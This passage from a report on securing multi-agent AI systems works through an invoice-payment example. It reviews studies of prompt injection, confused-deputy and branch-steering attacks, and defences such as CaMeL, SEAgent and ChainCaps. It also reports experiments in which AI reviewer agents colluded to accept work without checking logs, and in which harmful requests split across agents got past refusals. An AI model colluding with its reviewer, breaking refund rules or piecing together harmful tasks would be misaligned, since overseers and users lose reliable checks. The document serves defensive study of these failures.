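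Measured correlations between different language models' errors are not far below 0.5. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, on questions with known answers. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of mostly easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average of 0.39 among nine somewhat older models on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. With *q* = 0.1, correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 mean that two reviewers both pass 4.4% to 5.1% of bad invoices. These figures are not predictions for forged invoices, which two models may be more or less likely to misjudge together.

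Choosing a reviewer from another developer brought little benefit in two sets of tests. In Chen's tests, the correlation was 0.53 and 0.40 for models from the same family, and 0.46 and 0.38 for models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. They tested 15 open-weight models with reasoning switched off, and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

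The reason is that each reviewer's own accuracy matters too. For reviewers with different error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the formula becomes

> *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose a company replaces the second reviewer with a model that lowers *r* from 0.5 to 0.3 but passes 20% of bad invoices instead of 10%. The two reviewers then jointly pass 5.6% of bad invoices, slightly more than before.

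Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. The paper also used some models' answers to grade others. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. A more accurate model still makes fewer errors, so it can be the better reviewer even if it shares a larger proportion of them with the model it reviews.

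Adding voters to a panel soon stops helping. Under a standard formula, *k* voters with average correlation *r* are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent voters, so Kohli's nine judges are equivalent to 2.2. On the main test, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and a majority vote did no better than the best single judge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone.

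Estimates based on pairs of reviewers can also understate how often a whole panel fails. Suppose that three reviewers each pass 10% of bad invoices and that every pair jointly passes 1%, as it would if the two were independent. All three might still pass as many as 1%, ten times the 0.1% that full independence would give. Chen found a similar gap in a study where all 67 models failed together on 5.2% of mathematics problems, while estimates based on pairs predicted about 2%.

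### Using one model to review another

These studies mostly compare models that answer the same question separately. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how well models review existing work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song's procedure planted 150 errors in them. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 64 of the errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come more from using a more capable reviewer than from using a different one. A lightweight model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the same-model reviewer. The automatic scoring may also have missed errors that Claude found, because it looked for Korean keywords and many of Claude's reviews were in English.

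A company is therefore probably best off choosing the most accurate reviewer available, and preferring a different model when two are about equally accurate. It can check the choice by sending both reviewers known bad invoices and counting how many pass both. If it has none, it can use a partial test from Gorbett and colleagues, which asks each reviewer separately whether to accept a claim and its exact opposite, such as "this account matches the supplier's usual one" and "this account differs from it". If both reviewers accept both claims, they must share an error. The test does not detect a shared error when both reviewers accept the false claim and reject the true one.

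Different models will also fail together if they rely on the same false evidence. When the reader agent passes on a wrong account number, every reviewer who sees only the reader's record will approve the payment. Giving the second reviewer the original invoice, or a confirmed phone number for the supplier, may lower the correlation between the reviewers' errors more than changing the model would.

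### Separation of duties

Separation of duties is the rule that no participant can complete a sensitive transaction alone. It differs from a second opinion because the participants do different jobs. In the invoice system, whoever can add an account to the supplier register should not also be able to draft or send payments. Letting the reader agent also edit the register in effect broke this rule.

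The calculation for shared errors applies here too. Suppose a fraudster can take control of each of two agents with probability 0.02. If the two attacks succeed independently, the fraudster controls both with probability 0.0004. If the agents run on the same model and read the same email, one hidden instruction may work on both. At *r* = 0.5, the probability is 0.0102, about 25 times as high. Two agents also give less separation than the organisation chart suggests if they share a bank credential or if one employee can rewrite both their prompts.

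### When the reviewer and the reviewed cooperate

Separated duties fail if the participants work together against their principal. Economists' theory of such collusion goes back to a model that Jean Tirole published in 1986. The working-paper version, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), describes a worker who makes pieces, some of them faulty. The principal can see only that the pieces arrive, so hires a supervisor to inspect a sample and report the faults. If the principal can observe all payments among the three, a supervisor on a fixed wage has no reason to lie, and the principal can base the worker's pay on the report.

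But if the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, the two do best by reporting few faults, whatever the supervisor saw, and sharing the worker's extra pay. In this extreme case the report is worthless and the principal would not hire a supervisor. The supervisor becomes useful if the principal can observe something related to quality, such as customers' complaints, and tie the supervisor's pay to it. The secret reward is often something other than money. Tirole cites studies of French workplaces in which foremen who covered for their workers got a quieter shop in return.

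A simplified calculation shows what a designer can change. Suppose the supervisor has found a fault and can hide the evidence but cannot invent any. Reporting the fault earns a bonus *w*. Hiding it saves the worker an amount *G*, which the worker can repay as a favour if the two work together again. This happens with probability *d*, and only a share *k* of what the worker gives up reaches the supervisor as a benefit. Collusion can then pay only if

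> *d* × *k* × *G* > *w*.

With *G* = $100, *k* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.9, a bonus of $54 is enough to prevent it. If the company rotates supervisors so that *d* falls to 0.2, $12 is enough. Tirole gives this as a reason organisations move managers between jobs and hire outside consultants, even though people who work together longer usually know more about each other's work.

The company can also lower *G* by making the worker's pay depend less on the report, but the worker then has less reason to do good work. Raising *w* is also risky, because a large bonus rewards false accusations if the supervisor can invent evidence. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) shows that a principal can sometimes do better by varying the bonus at random and telling only the supervisor its size. For example, a worker with $100 at stake can always buy off a supervisor whose known bonus is $50. If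 the bonus is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the worker's best offer is $50, and the supervisor refuses it half the time. Whether random bonuses are best depends on what each side already knows privately.

Restricting communication makes favours harder to arrange and so lowers *k*. For instance, the company could let the preparer and the reviewer exchange only fixed fields, in a channel that it logs. The reviewer would then lose explanations that might have helped. Such limits also do little if the reviewer agrees to stop checking invoices. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this form of collusion from false reporting. Sending known bad invoices through the system can expose a reviewer who no longer checks them.

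Who chooses the reviewer also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year field experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, 233 of the 473 plants had auditors who were randomly assigned to them and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies rechecked some of the auditors' reports, and in the second year accurate auditors earned a bonus. Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment made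 these changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve alone.

### Collusion between AI reviewers

AI agents can collude too, as experiments on price-setting have found, and they may continue after the reward for colluding ends. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's coding work. A stated rule allowed an agent to accept the other's work only after reading the complete log, which was too long for the channel between them. The reward usually favoured acceptance, and pairs learned to accept without the log. After Cahyono told them that the reward had ended, both agents still accepted in 56% of later rounds with GPT-6-Luna, 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 97% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The experiment tested only one model per family, so it cannot show whether stronger models collude less.

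Rotation had mixed results. When Cahyono replaced one agent with a newcomer after the reward had ended, the newcomer always refused to accept without the log, but the remaining agent often still accepted without it. While the reward continued, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of the 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model. Erasing both agents' memories after the reward ended stopped the collusion in every case.

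Making honest review possible also helped. Once the channel could carry complete logs, agents that had been colluding accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work, even though they kept their memories. A company that requires its reviewer to compare each draft with the original invoice should therefore make sure the approval screen can display the invoice.

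## What access control and information-flow rules can guarantee

Reviewers can make the same mistake or collude, so a company may want limits that hold whatever its agents and reviewers decide. Computer security offers such limits, and some come with a mathematical proof that a given bad outcome cannot happen. The proofs depend on assumptions, which are harder to satisfy with agents built on language models because these agents may follow instructions in the text they read.

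### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of principles for protecting information in computers. One is least privilege, which rules out letting the reader agent edit the supplier register. Another is complete mediation, which requires software to check every access. A guard that compares each payment with the register doesn't meet this requirement if the payer can bypass the guard by logging in to the bank's website with a saved password.

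Many organisations apply least privilege through role-based access control. An administrator gives permissions to a role, and whoever fills the role receives them. This makes it easy to replace the model behind the payer, but the role has to cover everything the payer might need to do, so it permits paying every registered supplier even when today's task concerns only one. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, where they count any action beyond the smallest set that the user's request requires as privilege escalation. They acknowledge that a system often cannot know this set in advance.

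Harm can also occur when every agent stays within its permissions. A confused deputy is a program that someone without its authority tricks into misusing that authority. Ji and colleagues staged an example in which a user installs a web-search agent from an outside source, with hidden instructions to ask the other agents to unlock the front door. The search agent has no permission to operate the lock, but the smart-lock agent does, and it complies. The action passes a check of the smart-lock agent's permissions, so to stop it, a guard would have to trace the request back to the search agent. In the invoice system, the payer is the likely deputy, because a fraudster has no bank credential but can write to agents that influence the payer.

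### Why visibility and permission depend on each other

Prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in data, is possible because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. Developers filter incoming text and train models to ignore injected instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) points out that these defences generally rely on learned behaviour and so give no hard guarantee.

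The main risk of letting an ordinary program read another file is that it will reveal the contents, but letting an agent read the file may also allow whoever wrote it to steer the agent's other actions. A designer therefore has to consider what an agent can read together with what it can do. It may be reasonable to let one agent read strangers' mail and another make payments, but letting a single agent do both is dangerous.

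Information-flow control deals with such combinations by attaching labels to data. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, use two marks in their examples, *U* for untrusted and *S* for secret. A value can carry either mark, both or neither. When a program combines several values, the result carries every mark that any of them had:

> email from a supplier {*U*} + payroll file {*S*} → summary of both {*U*, *S*}

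A guard then checks the labels wherever a value could do harm. It can block an *S* value from entering an outgoing email or a *U* value from determining who receives a payment. The labels record provenance, so the guard does not have to detect suspicious text.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Labels are hard to use with a single model. Once it has read a stranger's email, anything it writes may depend on that email, so a strict guard would have to treat all its later output as untrusted. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, avoids this by dividing the agent in two, a pattern that Willison had proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the mechanism. If the finance officer types "Pay the invoice that Acme emailed today," it works like this:

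1. A planner model sees the officer's request and a description of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the email, extracts the account and amount, and sends the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the email in a variable whose contents the planner never sees.
3. When the program needs information from the email, the interpreter passes the text to a second model, which is quarantined: it has no tools and can only return an answer, such as an account number.
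4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. Values computed from others inherit their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels and then allows or refuses the call.

An instruction in the email cannot add a second payment, because the planner finished the program before either model read the email. The instruction can still make the quarantined model return the wrong account number. Ji and colleagues showed this weakness in a smart home. The owner asked CaMeL to give a daughter access to the house, using an ID from a recent message. Text in the message replaced the ID with an attacker's, so CaMeL followed the correct plan but gave the attacker access.

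A policy against using IDs from untrusted messages would have blocked both the attack and the legitimate request, because the daughter's real ID also arrived in an untrusted message. Invoices pose the same problem, since suppliers' account numbers come from outside. A better program would take only the supplier's name from the invoice and look up the account in the register. A false name could still cause a payment to the wrong supplier, but not to an unregistered account.

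This security can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a re-run of CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, chat and travel tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. The SecureClaw system, which lets the agent keep choosing tools as results arrive, completed 59 while keeping attack success low. The re-run needed an adapter to connect CaMeL to the benchmark, which may have affected CaMeL's score.

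CaMeL's policies account for part of the loss. Garby and colleagues report that switching them on halves CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The planner also has to write code for data it has not seen, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These tests used no data policies, so they measure only the effect of separating planning from reading.

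### When secure agents form an insecure system

Protecting each agent in this way may not protect the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running GPT-5.2 with its own CaMeL. The orchestrator, which delegates parts of a task to the other agents, had to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. It asked a database agent for the records and a notification agent to deliver the summary. A malicious instruction in the database did not affect the plans of the orchestrator or the database agent. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

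The untrusted text lost its label when it passed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general for agents that call one another as tools. If any tool returns untrusted data and agents can freely use results in their requests, there is at least one task in which that data shapes another agent's plan.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each request an instruction channel, which the receiving planner reads, and a data channel, whose contents keep their labels and stay hidden from that planner. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the invoice system, the reader could send the preparer an account number as data but could not turn a sentence from the email into an instruction.

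Peters-Gill and colleagues compared the designs on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks per model:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that got past the separately protected agents crossed from one agent to another. On AssetOpsBench, the second channel lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. Those two models had less security to gain, because they resisted nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo test even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that in a large-scale test, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model tested.

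### Three other designs for whole systems

Mandatory access control applies central rules that the participants cannot waive. SEAgent, a system proposed by Ji and colleagues, labels every tool, agent and database, for example as trusted or unverified, and gives each tool a sensitivity level. While the agents work, it records in a graph which participants have passed information to which others. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph's paths against its rules. One rule forbids any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many agents lie between them. This rule blocks the door attack because the graph contains a path from the search agent through the smart-lock agent to the lock.

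SEAgent stopped every attack in two benchmarks, including AgentDojo, where 39% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. Both benchmarks tested single agents. For attacks between agents, Ji and colleagues rely on the door example, and they switched the rules off when they measured usefulness on a multi-agent benchmark. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule matches, so it doesn't block attack paths the designer forgot to cover.

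A second design restricts what each agent sees as well as what it can do. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026), each agent can read only the data for its role and cannot change anything directly. It submits proposed changes to a central component, which sees everything and checks each proposal against a fixed list of invariants (statements that must always be true). The component makes a change only if all the invariants still hold, and it records every decision in a log that nobody can alter.

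To define the roles, a designer lists what each process needs to read and write and groups processes whose needs largely overlap. If a role would give its processes access to data they don't need, the designer splits the role.

The central check prevents errors that narrow visibility can cause. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each proposal fits the budget on its own, but together they exceed it, so the central component accepts one and rejects the other. Sterling proves that the invariants hold no matter how wrong or malicious the proposals are, and supplies working code for healthcare billing and for disclosing security flaws.

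ChainCaps, the third design, attaches permissions to data. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, give every value a list of the destinations it may reach. When a tool combines values, the result may go only to destinations that all the inputs and the tool allow:

> allowed(output) = allowed(tool) ∩ allowed(input 1) ∩ … ∩ allowed(input *k*)

The symbol ∩ means "keep only what appears in every list." If salary data may appear on the user's screen but not in an email, and public statistics may go to both, a summary of the two may appear only on the screen. Rewriting the summary cannot restore permission to email it, because an intersection never adds a destination. So when ChainCaps allows a value to reach a destination, every source that contributed to the value must originally have had permission to go there, unless someone deliberately released the value with a signed, single-use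 token.

Jiang and colleagues tested the system on 82 tasks with five models. The attack success rate fell from 25–68% to at most 4.8%, and the agents still completed 96–100% of legitimate tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 benefited less than the older Sonnet 4 because it already resisted more attacks without the system. The remaining successful attacks mostly used routes the software could not fully monitor, such as a script that ran later.

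The idea of shrinking permissions is simple to prove correct, but an organisation also has to describe each tool accurately to get these results. In a separate test, descriptions written by experts blocked every attack, and those written with a checklist blocked 90.9%. Naive descriptions blocked only 27.3% and also stopped half of the legitimate tasks.

The three designs would treat the forged invoice differently:

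| Design | What it checks | Effect on the forged invoice |
|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | The path from a labelled source to a tool | Blocks it if a rule bars outside mail from leading to payments, but then blocks genuine invoices too |
| Role slices with a central check | Whether all invariants hold after the change | Blocks it if an invariant requires the account to be on the register |
| ChainCaps | Whether every source may reach the destination | Blocks it if outside mail may not reach the payment tool, but then blocks genuine invoices too |

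A company could use ChainCaps to keep payroll data out of emails to suppliers and a central check to compare payments with the register.

### Permissions that shrink when agents delegate

The same principle can apply when agents delegate work to other agents. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) requires that a delegate have only permissions that its delegator also has. If every delegation follows this rule, no one in the chain can have a permission that the first participant lacked.

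*AGENTCAP* (2026) enforces the rule with signed tokens. When an agent presents a token, the software checks every signature and limit back to the start of the chain, and checks whether anyone has revoked a permission along the way. It treats a request for broader authority as invalid.

A subset rule alone does not limit totals. A payer that may send up to $5,000 could give the same limit to three helpers, which could then send a combined $15,000. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds budgets for a whole session, including limits on irreversible effects and computing expenses. The underlying software tracks use against these limits, which the agents cannot change.

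The subset rule also does not ensure that a delegate's action serves the original request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how an orchestrator may summarise the task, a second agent may receive only part of the summary, and the final tool may receive a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The paper recommends tying permissions to a particular task, but says the existing proposals are early and depend on tool providers adopting them.

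### Rules about timing

A guard needs a log of earlier events to enforce the rule that large payments wait for the officer's approval. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that keeps such a log. When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C uses a solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all be true at once, to check whether the log would still satisfy every rule with that call added. If it would not, Agent-C has the model generate another call.

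One rule in their tests requires a customer-service agent to identify the customer before opening an order. To satisfy it, the customer lookup in the log must have succeeded, and the order must exist and belong to that customer. If the rule required only that the log contain a lookup, a fraudster could identify themselves truthfully and then ask for someone else's order.

Another rule requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this rule in its prompt but still tried to send a refund to a different account when a customer insisted. Across the tests, Agent-C raised compliance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The models also completed slightly more tasks, probably because Agent-C helps them find a permitted action instead of only refusing a forbidden one.

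Some requirements are harder to check one action at a time. For example, a company may want every invoice to end in either payment or rejection. No single action breaks this rule, since the agent could always settle the invoice later. Nikolaou and colleagues check such requirements before work begins. Their system, CaMeLoT, turns the planner's program into a map of every path it could take and searches the map for a violation:

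> always (the agent sends a draft ⇒ the officer has already approved it)
>
> always (an invoice arrives ⇒ eventually the company pays or rejects it)

If CaMeLoT finds a violation, it returns the offending path to the planner and prompts it for a new program. In a test based on a cybersecurity team, it caught seven plans that each broke a different rule. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one of them. Nikolaou and colleagues expected this because they had chosen rules that CaMeL was not built to express.

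A formal rule can easily miss its purpose. One of these rules is meant to ensure that a person approves before the agent disconnects a computer, but it checks only that the program has called the function that requests approval. It therefore works only if that function stops the program when the person refuses.

Checking in advance also misses facts that emerge later. CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies from the program alone. The other six depended at least partly on information such as who could read a file at that moment. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this problem is unavoidable and that no single guard can certify every kind of safety. In their example, a care robot's plan follows all its instructions, but one of the rooms turns out to be closed for a medical procedure.

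### What a proof leaves open

Like any guarantee that depends on a guard, these proofs hold even for untested behaviour, but they assume that the rules and labels are correct, that every relevant action passes through the guard, and that the software works as described.

Sterling excludes wrong rules from the guarantee, because if an invariant does not match the real policy, the system will enforce it and still misbehave. A fraudulent account on the register has the same effect, because a payment to it satisfies the rule.

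Actions that the rules permit can also cause harm. Suppose the planner's program pays overdue invoices at once and sends the rest to the officer. A fraudster can avoid review by writing "overdue" on an invoice, without adding any step to the program. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies CaMeL's separation to agents that operate a computer through its screen, calls this branch steering. It found that some of these attacks remained possible even with additional defences. A designer can reduce the danger by making every branch safe, such as by requiring the same approval for all large invoices.

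The software may also differ from the design. Garby and colleagues found two ways CaMeL's labels can fail to protect a secret. In one, a program reveals something about a bank balance by skipping a step, because CaMeL does not label a value that the program leaves unchanged. In the other, a part of the software that CaMeL does not track repeatedly restarts the program, and each attempt can reveal a little more.

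A blocked tool call can still leak private information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses computer-checked proofs to analyse a simple agent with CaMeL-style labels. The design protects the user's private notes if an attacker sees only which tool the guard blocked, but not if the attacker also sees the content of the blocked request.

Garby and colleagues prove their theorems about the same program that runs the agent, which narrows the gap between design and software. Two attacks still succeeded in 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks, so a proof about how labels spread does not rule out every attack that a benchmark counts. The protected agent was about as useful as CaMeL without its policies.

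A guard that refuses too much makes a system less useful, and staff may switch it off. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured how this loss of usefulness depends on the number of agents, the distribution of tools and the communication topology (who can send messages to whom). Balancing direct communication with separate contexts helped, but better system design could recover only part of the loss.

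Another option is to ask a person for approval whenever an action would break a rule. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes that agents look for plans that need few approvals. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line tool for agents, keeps labels on files between sessions so it can allow safe actions without asking. A comparison sandbox needed 5.8 times as many approvals per completed office-type task.

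That figure assumes an ideal approver. Each approval of an exception makes the guarantee depend on the approver's judgement, whether the approver is a person or a classifier. If the approver wrongly grants 10% of harmful requests for exceptions, the guard stops at most 90% of them.

### How often evaluations test the whole system

Protecting each agent may not protect the system, so evaluations need to show what effect the interaction between agents has. In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, including 44 whose main purpose was evaluation. Twenty-one of those 44 studied failures that could also affect a single agent, but only six of them compared the system with a single agent. The other 15 can show that an attack works, but not whether having several agents makes it worse.

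Other failures, such as collusion, have no single-agent equivalent. For these, Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the system and changing the interaction, for example by removing a channel between two agents. Of 36 evaluations that studied such failures, 12 did this. (Some evaluations belong to both groups.) Peters-Gill and colleagues' comparison of separate CaMeL agents with multi-CaMeL is a test of this kind, because it keeps the agents and tasks the same and changes how the agents exchange requests.

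Attack success rates are also hard to compare across evaluations. Thirteen of the 44 calculate one, but they count different things, such as messages, agents or complete runs. A defence that lowers the rate per message may still let an attack through if the attacker can send many messages or use another route. Yang and colleagues also found that 42 of the 44 evaluations kept the same participants throughout, so those evaluations reveal little about systems in which agents join, leave or create new agents while work is under way.

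## Experiments that divide work among AI agents

Dividing a job among several agents lets a designer give each agent fewer tools, in line with the principle of least privilege. It can also leave no agent responsible for judging the job as a whole. Researchers measure these effects by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. The results depend on the kind of task, how the agents divide it and which model they run on. Stronger models have usually shown smaller differences between the single agent and the team, though not on every task.

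### Harmful requests split into small steps

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents refuses harmful requests as reliably as a single agent. Posing as a malicious user, the researchers gave the agents 100 harmful tasks in a web browser, 160 in coding and 44 on a desktop computer. They added harmless tasks to measure usefulness. None of the agents' prompts mentioned safety, so any refusal came from the model's training.

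The simplest of the 13 designs is one agent with all the tools. In some others, an orchestrator receives the user's request and passes the work to a single executor as a general goal, as a detailed plan or one action at a time. In others, the orchestrator divides the work among two, three or four specialists. With four browser specialists, for example, each can do only one thing: click, fill in forms, scroll or open pages. The remaining designs change which agents can communicate with each other or how much of the earlier work they see.

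For each harmful task, Hagag and colleagues recorded one of four outcomes:

- The system refused while planning.
- An agent refused later, after receiving its part of the work.
- The agents took at least one harmful action but did not finish.
- The agents completed the harmful task.

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, completed these shares of the harmful tasks:

| Design | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
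|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and executor, general goal | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator and executor, detailed plan | 5.0% | 23.1% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and executor, one action at a time | 3.0% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and three specialists | 27.0% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
| Orchestrator and four specialists (star) | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
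| Four specialists in a chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Four specialists in a mesh | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

In the browser, moving from one agent to two specialists nearly quadrupled completed harm. Success on harmless tasks also rose slightly, from 92.9% to 95.2%, a difference of only one task out of 42. A company that tested only usefulness would therefore have had no warning of the danger.

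In one pair of transcripts, the user asked for an email that impersonated a vendor to obtain confidential project details. A single GPT-4o agent recognised the deception and refused. When a team of agents received the same request, the orchestrator told the form-filling specialist to enter an address, a subject and a message, then told the clicking specialist to press "Send". Each instruction looked like ordinary office work on its own, and no agent refused.

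### Who sees the whole request

Hagag and colleagues attribute the increase to fragmentation. Each time the orchestrator calls a specialist, the specialist starts with only the new instruction in its context. It does not see the user's request, the orchestrator's reasoning or the other specialists' work, so it has little chance of recognising the harm.

This can be only part of the explanation, because the orchestrator sees the whole request. Refusals during planning fell from 75% of harmful browser tasks with one agent to 40% with two specialists, so the orchestrator must have become more willing to go ahead. Dividing the work more finely did not steadily increase harm. The system with four specialists completed fewer harmful tasks than the one with two, although each specialist could do less. An orchestrator that gave a single executor one action at a time completed only 3% of the harmful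 tasks.

Hagag and colleagues also observe that the orchestrators divided tasks without assessing whether they were safe. The prompt told an orchestrator to choose the next specialist and give it a specific instruction, which may have distracted the orchestrator from whether the task should be done. The problem may therefore come from the orchestrator's duties as well as from what the specialists could see. A designer could make one agent responsible for judging the original request before anyone divides it, but the experiments did not include such a role or any guard.

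The invoice system could have the same weakness. Suppose a dishonest employee asks the system to invent a supplier and pay it $4,000. An agent that sees this request has good reason to refuse, but that reason is hidden from a preparer that receives only a name, an amount and an account number.

Hagag and colleagues tested only dishonest users, so their results do not count against designs such as CaMeL, which hide information to protect against outsiders.

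### Effects that change direction

Simple delegation to one executor reduced the share of harmful tasks completed in the browser but raised it in coding. Coding specialists also refused much more often than browser specialists. With three coding specialists, refusals during planning fell from 84.4% to 13.8%, but agents refused another 38.8% of the tasks after receiving their part. Increasing the number of specialists from two to four reduced the share of harmful tasks completed from 25.6% to 17.5%. Hagag and colleagues suggest that overlap may have helped, because several coding specialists could run Python while each browser specialist had different tools. Having an orchestrator divide the coding work among specialists was still a poor choice overall, because these teams completed more harmful tasks than one agent did and only 38–48% of the harmless ones, compared with 58% for one agent.

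The best topology changed too. In a star, all messages pass through the orchestrator; in a chain, each agent passes its output to the next in a fixed order; and in a mesh, any agent can delegate to any other. The star was the riskiest in the browser, and the chain was the riskiest in coding and on the desktop. The coding chain went from design to writing, then review, then testing. Hagag and colleagues think this order made a harmful request look like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents.

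They explain the browser mesh's low rate of harm by the fact that every agent in it could see the user's goal and refuse. But agents in the coding and desktop meshes could also see the goal, and those meshes completed more than twice as many harmful tasks as a single agent. The desktop figures are uncertain because they rest on few tasks, with 4.5% representing two tasks and 15.9% representing seven. GPT-4o also failed almost all the harmless desktop tasks, so the desktop results provide little evidence about any trade-off between safety and usefulness.

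If missing information caused most of the harm, letting agents see more should have reduced it. Hagag and colleagues tested this by showing each agent its own earlier reasoning, and then the full history of every agent's actions, observations and reasoning. GPT-4o completed these shares of the harmful tasks:

| Team | Private memory | Own reasoning added | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, star | 31.0% | 32.0% | 33.0% |
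| Browser, mesh | 7.0% | 11.0% | 8.0% |
| Coding, star | 17.5% | 21.2% | 23.8% |
| Coding, mesh | 20.6% | 19.4% | 15.0% |
| Desktop, star | 9.1% | 13.6% | 9.1% |
| Desktop, mesh | 13.6% | 15.9% | 18.2% |

Only the coding mesh improved consistently. The coding star and the desktop mesh got worse at each step, and Hagag and colleagues count the other three as showing no effect. A shared history can help an agent notice a harmful pattern, but it also gives the agent more of the context it needs to finish a harmful task. In the browser star, a history that would normally have revealed the goal made almost no difference, which is further evidence that the specialists' narrow view was not the only problem.

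Shared memory had one clear benefit, raising the browser mesh's success on harmless tasks from 81.0% to 97.6% while completed harm rose only from 7% to 8%. The mesh with shared memory did slightly better than a single agent on both measures, so dividing work does not always force a designer to trade safety for usefulness.

### Stronger models in the same designs

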